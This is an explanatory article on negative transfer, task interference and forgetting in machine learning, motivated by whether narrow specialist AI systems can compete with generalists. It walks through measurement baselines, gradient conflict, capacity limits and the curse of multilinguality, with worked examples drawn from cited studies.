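# Negative transfer and task interference as limits on generalization across domains

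## What are negative transfer, interference and forgetting, and how are they measured?

In machine learning, transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. The effect is often positive. For example, a network gets better at steering along a road when it also learns to find the road's edges. Negative transfer occurs when training on something else makes a model worse at a task. One possible cause is task interference, in which tasks that share a network during joint training impede one another's learning. Another is forgetting, in which a model can lose a skill it already had when it trains on new data without the old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is sharp.

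Negative transfer and interference matter for AI safety because some safety proposals rely on building narrow systems and keeping them narrow. A narrow system is competent in one domain or a few, however strong it is there. A common objection is that broad training always produces a better system, so whoever wants the best protein designer will have to train a generalist, a single set of weights that works in many domains. The strength of this objection depends on whether training on other domains helps or hurts performance, and by how much. If extra domains nearly always help, the objection is very strong. If they hurt performance, and still do so in large models, then a specialist (a model trained on, or tuned for, one domain) can compete with a generalist.

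### The machinery in brief

A neural network is a calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Large language models have billions of them. During training, a program feeds the network examples and computes the loss, a number that rises as the network's outputs get worse. It then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. The program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the cycle. Since most parameters serve many tasks, an adjustment made for one task also changes the network's performance on others. A network's capacity is how much it can represent and retain at a given size.

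Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge, mixed body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, which in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) consists of fixed example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own attempts with a reward and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The base model is the model from which any of this further training starts.

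A mixture of experts is a network in which each input activates only some of the parameter blocks, so different inputs can use different parameters. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

### Three signs, two processes

Transfer can be positive, zero or negative, and one recent experiment produced all three. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, trained several specialists from the same vision-language model, which scored 58.3 out of 100 on science and mathematics questions. Training on general questions about images raised that score to 63.1, while training instead on embodied understanding (the reasoning about physical scenes that a robot needs) lowered it to 50.6. Training on science and mathematics moved the embodied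 score from 51.0 to 51.5, which counts as zero transfer because re-running the tests on an unchanged model can shift a domain's score by as much as 0.7.

The drop to 50.6 is a case of forgetting, since the base model had the skill and was then trained without science or mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes the usual measure of forgetting. Researchers train a model on one field, such as mathematics, and record its accuracy there, then train it further on a second field, such as science, and test it on the first again. The later accuracy minus the earlier one is the transfer from the second field back to the first, and a negative value means forgetting.

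Interference in joint training differs from forgetting in that all the data are present throughout and no skill has to decline. The model performs worse on a task than it would have without the other tasks, and detecting this requires training a second model for comparison. Mixing some of the old data back in is an obvious remedy to try for forgetting, but it can't help with interference between tasks whose data are already in the mix.

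Both processes differ from an absence of transfer, which leaves a model narrow but doesn't make it worse at anything. A chess program that can't translate French hasn't lost an ability, because it was never taught French and learning chess didn't help. In *When Domains Interact*, a small language model's scores on logic problems and puzzles barely changed with RL on other subjects and rose mainly with training on the same kind of problem.

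### Where the ideas come from

The idea of transfer predates machine learning and comes from educational psychology. For neural networks, the standard account is *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997), which expands on a proposal in a shorter conference paper (Caruana, 1993). Caruana trains one network on several related tasks in parallel. The tasks share a layer of hidden units, so features learned for one task are available to the others.

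In one test, the network had to choose a steering direction from a simulated strip of road. Caruana added eight side tasks, such as locating the road's edges and judging whether it had one lane or two. The network trained on all the tasks had about 16% less steering error than the best single-task network and 28% less than the average one, although it saw no additional road images. To check that the content of the side tasks was responsible, Caruana shuffled their labels at random among the images, and the benefit disappeared.

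*Multitask Learning* mostly argues for training tasks together, but it has a short section on when this hurts. A network that predicted a robot's sensor readings at four distances did 11% better than separate networks at eight metres and about 3% worse at one metre. The loss at one metre was not statistically significant, but Caruana conjectured from it that joint training may help hard tasks at the expense of easy ones. The paper also advises against optimising one network for every task at once, a practice that has since become common. Caruana argued that side tasks are there to improve a main task, and that where a trade-off exists, it is usually best to optimise one task at a time and let the others degrade.

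*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) credits the first study of negative transfer to *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues, 2005). The task was to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation, using 3,966 labelled decisions from twenty-one people, eight from a military exercise and thirteen from academia. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on between 2 and 32 examples from one person, together with all the examples from a second person. The second person's data helped when the two people made similar decisions, but when they didn't, the classifier did worse than it would have with the first person's examples alone.

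Rosenstein and colleagues also compared their classifier, which could learn how much weight to give the borrowed data, with a cruder one that pooled all the data. Theirs almost always did at least as well as the cruder one, but for many pairs of people it did worse than a classifier that used only the target person's examples. Whether their method looks successful therefore depends on which classifier it is compared with.

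### The baseline decides the verdict

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned this into a definition. Take a learning algorithm A, data S from the source task and data T from the target task, and let R be the expected error on the target. The negative transfer gap is

R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)),

where ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. Negative transfer occurs when the gap is above zero. The important detail is that A is the same in both terms. If the comparison were with the best possible method for the target data, a positive gap might reflect nothing more than a poor choice of method.

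Even with the algorithm fixed, someone must decide how large the comparison model is and how much training it gets. Suppose a hospital trains one network of 100 million parameters on a million X-rays, half labeled for fractures and half for the patient's age. The network correctly classifies 90% of new X-rays for fractures. Whether the age task appears to have helped can depend on the size and training of the model used for comparison.

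| Fracture-only network used as baseline (invented figures) | Parameters | Fracture X-rays in training | Correct | Transfer to fractures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size, equal data for the task | 100 million | 500,000 | 88% | positive (+2) |
| Equal size, equal total training compute | 100 million | 1,000,000 | 93% | negative (−3) |
| Half size, so that one network per task costs as much to run as the joint one | 50 million | 500,000 | 85% | positive (+5) |

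All of these verdicts are correct. The age labels did help when the number of fracture labels was fixed. But a hospital that cares only about fractures, and can get more fracture labels, would do better to use the whole training run for fractures. The half-size baseline is the right comparison for a hospital that needs both predictions from the same hardware.

In real measurements, too, the choice of baseline can turn a loss into a gain. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on every combination of five vision tasks, including depth estimation and edge detection. With their smaller network design, models that handled four tasks had a total loss 10.69% worse, on average, than four single-task networks of the same full size. The same models were 4.86% better than four quarter-size networks, which together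 used as much computation as the joint one. Models that handled two tasks were worse in both comparisons, by 7.56% and 1.15%.

Recent papers use different baselines. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) compares one model of 26 Atari games with models of equal size that are each trained on a single game, and reports a penalty for the shared model. This equal-size baseline is the hardest for a generalist to match. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) acknowledges that its shared planning module had three to five times as much training data as each specialist and several times as many updates, so it does not conclude that specialization is more effective in general.

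Whether transfer is positive or negative can also depend on the amount of data. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, describe a task's performance after n examples with curves such as c − exp(b − a·n), where c is the performance ceiling, a governs how much each example contributes, and b sets the starting point. Transfer may alter any of these. A partner task that raises initial performance but lowers the ceiling will therefore count as positive transfer when examples are scarce and as negative transfer when they are plentiful. Wang and colleagues expected a similar pattern, because abundant target data make a strong baseline, and adding even a slightly different source can then reduce performance. In the meeting data, though, both the help and the harm shrank as the target person's examples accumulated. More target data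 also lets a good algorithm identify which source information to ignore.

The measured effect of joint training can also depend on the choice of score. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang (2025) trained a joint network to predict three properties of alloys. Compared with single-task training, the share of variation in hardness that the network explained fell from 0.832 to 0.694. In predicting whether an alloy forms a glass, recall, the share of true cases found, rose from 0.617 to 0.722. But a standard measure of how well a model ranks true cases above false ones fell from 0.923 to 0.912 on the same task. This drop is small, but it suggests that the joint network had mostly become more likely to predict that any given alloy forms a glass.

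### Transfer matrices

With more than two tasks, researchers collect the results in a transfer matrix. Each row is a training task, each column is a test task, and each cell holds the score of the row's model on the column's test. An extra row gives the baseline, which is the base model's scores before training on any of the tasks. The diagonal cells show how well a model does on the task it was trained on, and the off-diagonal cells show transfer from one task to another.

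Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, built such a matrix by fine-tuning nine versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, each on 10,000 examples from one dataset. The cells below, in percent correct, cover school mathematics, programming, and two collections of shop reviews to be labeled by sentiment.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Flipkart reviews | Amazon reviews |
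|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (base) | 9.78 | 21.55 | 63.55 | 31.80 |
| Mathematics | 44.96 | 20.50 | 46.10 | 21.60 |
| Code | 19.18 | 29.38 | 70.90 | 28.10 |
| Flipkart reviews | 14.59 | 21.84 | 92.65 | 38.70 |
| Amazon reviews | 12.97 | 22.48 | 39.95 | 61.25 |

Such a matrix need not be symmetric, because the skills one task requires may be useful for another without the reverse being true. Training on code raised the mathematics score by 9.40 points, while training on mathematics lowered the code score by 1.05 points. On a test of about 2,000 items, a drop that small could be noise, so the safe reading is that mathematics training did not help with code. The asymmetry is more surprising for Flipkart and Amazon reviews, which are nominally the same task. Training on Flipkart reviews helped on Amazon reviews, but training on Amazon reviews lowered the Flipkart score by more than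 23 points.

Krishna and colleagues trace much of this to features of the data that have little to do with subject matter, such as the typical length of an answer or the mix of labels. About 81% of the Flipkart reviews are positive, whereas the Amazon reviews are spread evenly over five star ratings. When the researchers rebalanced Flipkart so that half its reviews were negative, the resulting model's score on film reviews fell from 77.15 to 57.80, even though the task was the same. One model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 5.85% on Flipkart, where random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. Because this is far below chance, the model had probably learned a way of answering that didn't fit the new test, rather than merely lost the ability to understand reviews. Some of the negative transfer recorded in a transfer matrix probably comes from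 superficial mismatches like this.

A matrix also depends on the model that produced it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave identical mathematics training to two base models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, and their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. A matrix from fine-tuning also does not predict the results of joint training. Standley and colleagues measured how well pairs of vision tasks trained together, and found no correlation (r = −0.12) with an earlier project's measurements of sequential transfer between the same pairs. Performance on depth and surface orientation, the pair with the best sequential transfer, was slightly worse on average when the two tasks shared a network.

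## Why does learning one task hurt another?

Tasks that share parameters can hurt one another for several reasons. Each has its own remedy, and a larger model addresses only some of them.

### Contradictory demands

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and is trained on task A, with loss (w − 1)², and task B, with loss (w + 1)². Training on either task alone brings its loss to zero, at w = 1 for A and w = −1 for B. Joint training minimises the sum, 2w² + 2, which is lowest at w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1. More data or longer training won't help, because w = 0 already minimises the sum.

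The model has no way to distinguish the tasks. Suppose it receives a label z, equal to 1 for task A and −1 for task B, and outputs w·z instead of w. Then w = 1 is right for both tasks. Adding a second parameter also removes the conflict, as long as the model has a way to match each parameter to its task.

Text datasets can conflict in the same way. One dataset might label the review "It does the job" as positive, while another gives it three stars out of five. A model given only the review can do no better than split its predictions between the two answers. Specifying the kind of answer in the prompt removes the contradiction.

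Missing labels are not the only obstacle to joint training. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that several earlier projects found joint training difficult, even though a task label should in principle be enough. They looked for a further cause in the training process.

### Conflicting gradients

A training step moves the parameters against the gradient, so two tasks with different gradients, g_A and g_B, call for different steps. To compare the two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

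cos φ = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|).

The cosine of the angle between the gradients of tasks A and B is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues call two gradients conflicting when the cosine is negative. In that case, a small gradient descent step on A's loss alone will raise B's loss.

Conflicting gradients can be harmless, since their sum is still the correct direction for lowering the total loss. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that conflict does damage when two other conditions also hold, a combination they call the "tragic triad". The first is that one gradient is much larger than the other, so the sum mostly follows it. The second is that the loss is strongly curved, so the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the effect of a full step. The step then helps the dominant task less than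 expected and hurts the other one more. In a two-parameter example in which each task's loss formed a curved valley, a standard optimizer stalled in one task's valley and never reached the place where the valleys meet.

Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes the first condition. For each task i, the algorithm goes through the other tasks in random order. Whenever task i's gradient conflicts with that of a task j, the algorithm makes the replacement

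g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) g_j.

This subtracts the part of g_i that points against g_j and keeps the part perpendicular to it. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are. The algorithm then adds up the results and takes a step.

If tasks A and B have gradients g_A = (4, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1), the cosine between them is about −0.71. Their sum, (3, 1), has a dot product of 12 with g_A and −2 with g_B, so a small training step would lower A's loss and raise B's. PCGrad changes g_A to (2, 2) and g_B to (0, 1), which add up to (2, 3). The dot products with the original gradients are now 8 and 1, so both losses fall, though A's falls more slowly than it would with the plain sum.

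PCGrad can't make progress when two tasks' gradients are exactly opposed. In the one-parameter example, this happens everywhere between −1 and 1, and the projection reduces both gradients to zero. If w starts at 0.9, it stays there with a total loss of 3.62, while ordinary training would bring the total down to 2. Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem, which covers two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, allows for this exception. They argue that exact opposition is unlikely in practice because training estimates gradients from small, noisy batches, which seems reasonable for networks with millions of parameters. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2021) object more generally that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and relies on the random order of the projections to work well. This suggests to them that removing the conflicting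 part of a gradient may not always be right.

Yu and colleagues reported large gains, including in simulated control tasks, and other researchers then proposed many similar methods, but the gains have not held up well. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding up the task losses, with the usual techniques for stabilising a network and limiting overfitting, did as well as the specialised optimizers or better. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports large experiments on language and vision tasks that found no improvement over ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses.

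Removing conflict may do so little because one task can hurt another even when the network fits its training data equally well. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) compared the accuracy of single-task and joint networks on new data at points where both had the same training loss. In one test, the main task was to classify pictures of clothing. Adding a second task made of more clothing pictures raised accuracy on the first, while adding the same pictures with shuffled labels lowered it. Both effects appeared early, when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. So the harm came from what the network had already learned by then, not from conflict stopping it before it had fitted its training data.

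Mueller and colleagues also varied the amount of conflict. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that divides into 20 classification tasks, and trained a few target tasks with different random sets of partners. When a target's gradient agreed less with the joint gradient, several measures of the training process got worse, including how sharply the loss rises around the final parameters. But accuracy on new photographs hardly depended on this agreement. The task of telling kinds of fish apart reached its highest accuracy with the partners whose gradients agreed least with its own.

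This is strong evidence against using conflict to predict negative transfer, at least on datasets like these, which a network trains on many times. With that much repetition, a network can fit the training data better without doing better on new data. But language model pretraining uses most of the text only once, so a lower training loss is nearly the same as better prediction of new text. Conflict that slows training could still hurt performance there.

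*Graph Coloring for Multi-Task Learning* (Patapati and Noronha, 2025) addresses gradient conflict by changing which tasks train together, without altering the gradients. The method keeps a running average of each task's gradient and links every pair of tasks whose gradients conflict by more than a threshold. It then sorts the tasks into groups that contain no linked pair and updates one group per step. Patapati and Noronha report better results than PCGrad and other methods on six datasets. Earlier gains of this kind shrank or vanished when other researchers tuned the plain baseline carefully, so that test would be worth repeating here.

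### Unequal scale and frequency

If we multiply A's loss by ten in the earlier one-parameter model, the sum is lowest at w = 9/11, or about 0.82. Measured on the original scale, A's loss falls from 1 to 0.03 and B's rises from 1 to 3.31. Showing the model ten examples of A for every example of B has the same effect on average. A task can therefore dominate a shared model just because its loss is in large units or its examples are common, even if no one considers it important.

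Even when every task is sampled equally often, one task can produce much larger gradients than the others. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used RL to train language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on equal shares of contest programming, a number puzzle, mathematics problems and questions about financial tables. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. In a second mixture of three mathematics datasets, the squared length of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the others. The gradient itself was therefore up to 5.7 times longer, as if arithmetic had a learning rate that much higher.

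The imbalance can do harm because the large gradients didn't come from the tasks with the most left to learn. Programming had some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic gained the least of the three mathematics datasets in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with large gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. They could not explain the imbalance by the tasks' rewards or by the length of prompts and answers. They compared two ways of mixing tasks, so their results don't show how much worse a model does on a task than one trained on that task alone.

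In principle, unequal loss weights affect where training ends up only if the tasks compete for parameters. If the toy model has a second parameter, so that each task has its own, the total loss is 10(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ + 1)². Its minimum is at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, and would be there even if the multiplier were 1,000 instead of 10. The weights then affect only how fast each task is learned. Real networks have far more parameters, but they also have far more to learn, so their tasks may still compete.

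### Limited capacity

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this competition. Huang and colleagues start from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. In the usual formula, one term shrinks as data increase and another shrinks only as the model grows, so a small model should fail to learn some part of its data however long it trains. They wanted to know which part it fails to learn and why.

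In one simplified network, every input passes through a shared layer of N numbers, where N is the model's width. Each task depends on certain features of the input, and a feature's strength is how much it reduces that task's loss. Every task has its own output layer, and the network always receives the task's identity, so the tasks don't place contradictory demands on it. The tasks share no features, which rules out positive transfer.

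Huang and colleagues prove that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as

utility = task frequency × feature strength.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and needs five features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. A rare task makes up the other 5% and needs one feature of strength 1.

| Order of learning | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
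|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, only one | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 trained on both tasks uses all its capacity for the common task and never keeps the rare feature. It could represent the rare feature only by dropping the common task's fourth feature, which would raise the total loss by about 0.009. A network of width 1 trained only on the rare task would learn it perfectly, so the rare task suffers negative transfer even compared with a specialist a quarter of the size. At width 5 the joint network keeps the rare feature, and at width 6 it can represent every feature.

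Increasing the rare task's share of the examples can also help the network learn it, without adding width. If that share rises from 5% to 6%, the rare feature's utility becomes 0.060, while that of the fourth common feature falls to just under 0.059. The network of width 4 then keeps the rare feature instead of the fourth common one. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger.

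This ranking describes where training ends. To show how a small network gets there, they analyse a single neuron that can point towards a common feature, a rare one, or somewhere in between. Let θ be its angle away from the common feature. When θ is small, each common example multiplies it by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, and each rare example multiplies it by about 1 + 2η. With η = 0.01 and 19 common examples for every rare one, the rare example increases the angle by about 2% and the common examples then shrink it by about 32%. The neuron therefore loses the little it learns from each rare example before the next one arrives.

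Once a wider network has fully learned a common task, that task no longer changes the parameters, so it can't erase what the network learns from other tasks. Huang and colleagues show that the combined gradient of the common tasks can't be longer than 2√(λδ), where λ is the highest utility among the common features and δ is the total utility of those the network has not yet learned. In the example, this limit is about 2.30 before any learning, 0.38 once the network has learned four of the common features, and zero once it has learned all five.

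Simulations with 32 tasks matched the predicted order. Running them ten times longer, for a million steps, didn't help the tasks that had failed to fit. In another test, the researchers repeatedly withheld the rarest task and then supplied the missing examples all at once, so its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task each time and lost it during the next gap, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

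Huang and colleagues then trained real language models, using the training code and text of OLMo, an openly published model family. The models came in five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and trained on up to 210 billion tokens. The researchers mixed examples of two invented tasks, which ordinary writing would not contain, into the text. In both tasks, 100 random tokens stood for the numbers 0 to 99. One task was to predict whether the first of two tokens had the lower number, and the other was to add the two numbers and drop any hundreds. The frequency of these examples ranged from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

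The larger models learned the tasks even when examples were too infrequent for the smaller ones to learn from. They also did well on pairs of tokens held back from training, so they had learned the hidden order and not just memorised pairs. On the comparison task, model size mattered most when examples were rare. With frequent examples, models of every size had about the same loss on the task once they were equally good at predicting ordinary text. At around one example per batch, the small models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued. Spacing also mattered, since a model that saw 100 examples once every 100 batches learned less than one that saw a single example in every batch.

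To measure interference, Huang and colleagues selected the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task. They computed the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient from the comparison task, which shows how the neurons would have to change to improve at that task. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million parameters and about 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the model with 1 billion. A positive similarity would normally mean that ordinary text helps with the task, but they attributed the small model's result to random collisions because its similarity varied widely from batch to batch. If so, the spread is a better measure of interference than the average. The spread was four or five times smaller in the larger model, while the average was about a thousand times smaller.

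The researchers describe these results as supporting evidence, not a complete account of why larger models learn more. Besides reducing interference, greater size could let models represent more and make better use of each example. The researchers did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained on far more data than is usual for their size. They chose task frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so much rarer tasks could behave differently. The gradient measurements cover only one set of neurons. The simplified network gives every task unrelated features, so it can't be used to measure how much room tasks save by sharing features.

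### Overlap between tasks

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, addresses sharing directly, with a limit that holds for any training method. Let Z be the representation that all tasks share, and let C be the most information that Z can carry about the input. Then

Σ I(Z; Y_t) ≤ C + TC.

The left side adds up the information that Z provides about the correct answer Y_t for each task t. TC, the total correlation, measures how much the answers to different tasks overlap.

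Suppose two yes-or-no tasks have even odds, so that each answer is worth one bit. If the two answers always agree, they share one bit, and a one-bit representation can serve both tasks fully. If the answers are unrelated, they share no information, and the same representation can answer one task fully or both partly. T unrelated tasks that each need b bits require a capacity of at least T × b bits, while a new task that mostly repeats old ones adds little to the capacity required.

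Khan tested the idea on BERT, an older language model, by keeping its weights fixed and training small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters. Each of twelve tasks was to detect one emotion in text. The score was the chance that the model ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. One adapter shared by all twelve tasks scored 0.708. Giving each group of tasks with similar gradients its own adapter, while keeping the total adapter size the same, raised the score to 0.821. On eight assorted language tasks, grouping raised the average score only from 0.712 to 0.723.

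The emotion result supports grouping better than the capacity explanation. If the shared adapter had simply been too small, enlarging it should have helped, but when Khan made it four times larger, its score fell slightly, to 0.682. Some of the harm probably came from the training process rather than from limited capacity.

Grouping by gradient similarity worked here even though Mueller and colleagues found that the same kind of measurement predicts accuracy poorly. Both findings can hold if gradient similarity is a sign that tasks are related but does not itself make one task help or hurt another. Khan proves a version of this for a simple linear model. In that model, when the answers to two tasks are positively correlated, their suitably rescaled gradients point in similar directions at the start of training. The theory does not cover tasks that provide complementary information, or what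 happens after training starts.

### Not knowing which data are useful

Even when capacity is plentiful and all the tasks agree, a learner may be unable to tell which datasets are useful. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, consider a learner with many datasets that all follow the same correct rule. Some are informative about the target task and others are mostly noise, but the learner isn't told which are which. Outside certain easy cases, no algorithm can guarantee better results than the target's own data would allow. An algorithm that is also given a ranking of the datasets by relevance can reach any desired accuracy.

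The proof required each dataset to have fewer than 2/β − 1 examples, where β runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when labels are less noisy. At β = 1/2, that means at most two examples. The proof left open whether larger datasets would let the learner compare sources and pick out the good ones.

In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) proved that, for any number of examples per dataset, there are collections in which the informative datasets are so hard to tell from the noisy ones that no algorithm can match one that knows which to use. But with n examples in each dataset, the proof needs at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) datasets. At β = 1/2 and ten examples each, that is ten billion. Hanneke and Xu leave open whether a learner could succeed with far fewer datasets.

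The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't imply problems for a model trained on a few dozen large datasets. It also limits how much a learner can gain from other tasks without showing that those tasks do harm, since a learner with data from its own task can ignore the rest. The result is more relevant to the common practice of pooling all the data. In one of Hanneke and Xu's examples, the error from pooling never falls below a fixed level, however large the datasets become, while a more careful algorithm's error falls in proportion to 1/n. In their main construction, though, pooling does almost as well as any algorithm can without extra information.

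### What a larger model can cure

Increasing model size helps most when tasks interfere because the model lacks capacity. It should also make unequal task weighting less harmful, because once the model can fit every task, the weights mainly affect the order in which it learns them. If gradients interfere because too many tasks depend on the same few neurons, a larger model should reduce that interference too, and the OLMo measurements suggest that it does.

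Interference depends on a model's size relative to how much it has to learn. By Khan's bound, a model with twice the capacity and twice as many unrelated tasks is as crowded as before. If a developer uses every increase in size to add more languages, images and games, each new model could still lack room for the rarest skills, even if it does better than its predecessor on every task they share.

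No model, whatever its size, can output both 1 and −1 for the same input, so contradictory demands need a label or a clearer prompt. Developers also can't tell which datasets are relevant by making the model larger, although they often know something about where their data came from. A larger generalist must still divide its training run among tasks, while a developer who needs one skill can use the whole run for it. With enough useful examples, that specialist can continue to outperform the generalist even when the generalist has spare capacity.

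## Does adding languages make a model worse at each of them?

Languages are among the best-measured cases of tasks sharing a model, because researchers can add any number of them and measure the same kind of loss on each. A model of fixed size gets worse at each language as it trains on more of them, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. The effect was severe in the small models where it was first observed, but is much weaker in models with billions of parameters. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining loss in performance comes from a shortage of capacity or from poor data.

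### The first experiments

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. The paper introduced XLM-R, a Facebook AI model that learned from text in 100 languages by filling in hidden words. To measure the effect of adding languages, they trained models of the same size on Wikipedia text in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. They fine-tuned each model to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, then tested it on the same task in the seven languages all the models shared.

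Going from 7 languages to 15 raised accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu. Little text is available in these low-resource languages, so they had the most to gain from text in other languages. With more than 15, accuracy fell in every language. The 100-language model averaged 67.7%, compared with 71.8% for the 7-language model.

Conneau and colleagues attributed the decline to limited capacity. Widening the network helped, and a wider 30-language model matched the original 7-language one. A wider 100-language model still did not match it, which they attributed to its vocabulary. All the languages shared a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, so each new language left fewer tokens for the others. In a separate test on 100-language models, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total size the same. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points,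 so too small a vocabulary explained some of the apparent shortage of capacity.

Even in these early models, whether sharing reduced accuracy depended on how the researchers fine-tuned the shared model. Seven single-language models, trained on a larger collection of web text, averaged 77.5% on the sentence task. A model shared across the seven languages averaged 76.2% after fine-tuning on English examples alone, but 80.0% after fine-tuning on translations of the examples into all seven. Learning the task from all the languages at once more than made up for the accuracy lost by sharing a model in pretraining.

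The original experiment also had a confound, because Conneau and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps, so a model with more languages saw less of each. To remove it, Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, trained models on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages in two ways. They kept the number of steps fixed in one set of runs, and in the other they trained models with more languages for longer, so that each saw as many examples of the 13 original languages as the 13-language model did. The performance of fully shared models fell in both sets, which means that the languages interfered with one another as well as reducing the training each received.

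Chang, Arnett and colleagues (*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, 2023) measured this interference across 252 languages, using more than 10,000 very small models with at most 45 million parameters. For each target language, they trained models on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of its text, where that much was available. They trained others on the same text plus up to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages. They reported each model's performance as the amount of target-language text a single-language model of the same size would need to match it.

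With only 1 million tokens of the target language, adding similar languages had the same effect on the largest of three model sizes as 33% more target-language text. Adding dissimilar languages had the same effect as 22% more. The gain in the smallest models was only 12%. With 1 billion tokens, however, adding other languages always hurt performance in the target language. The largest models performed as if they had lost 63% of their target-language text, and the smallest as if they had lost 88%. None of that text had actually been removed, so the added languages must have caused the harm.

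Larger models gain more and lose less from added languages, which suggests a capacity limit. Chang and colleagues concluded that training on very many languages might not be the best choice for any of them. They acknowledged that losses would be smaller in larger models, but expected that a model with enough capacity for tens of high-resource languages would be too large to be practical. Later experiments with models up to 180 times the size of theirs suggest much smaller losses.

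### How pairs of languages affect each other

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The training text covered more than 400 languages, and they tested the models on 48. One set of experiments measured how much training on one language helps or hurts performance in another.

For each pair, they trained a model of 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of the target language and noted its final loss. They then trained a model of the same size on equal parts of the target language and a second, source language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach that loss. The bilingual transfer score is

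score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed) / (tokens the single-language model used).

A score of 0 means that the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language. That is as much target-language text as the single-language model needed, so the source language neither helped nor hurt. A positive score means that the source language replaced some of the target-language text, and a negative score means that the bilingual model needed extra text to make up for interference.

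The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. By the formula, the bilingual models needed about 12% and 20% more target-language text, respectively, than a model trained on the target alone. So languages interfered with each other on average, even when they shared a script. Some closely related languages helped each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages, while Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language.

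How much one language helped another did not predict how much the second helped the first. The correlation between the two scores of a pair was −0.11. The two scores were closer when the languages shared both a script and a family. Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a hundred of these scores directly. They estimated the rest from how fine-tuning a multilingual model on one language changed its loss on another, a method that accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores they had measured.

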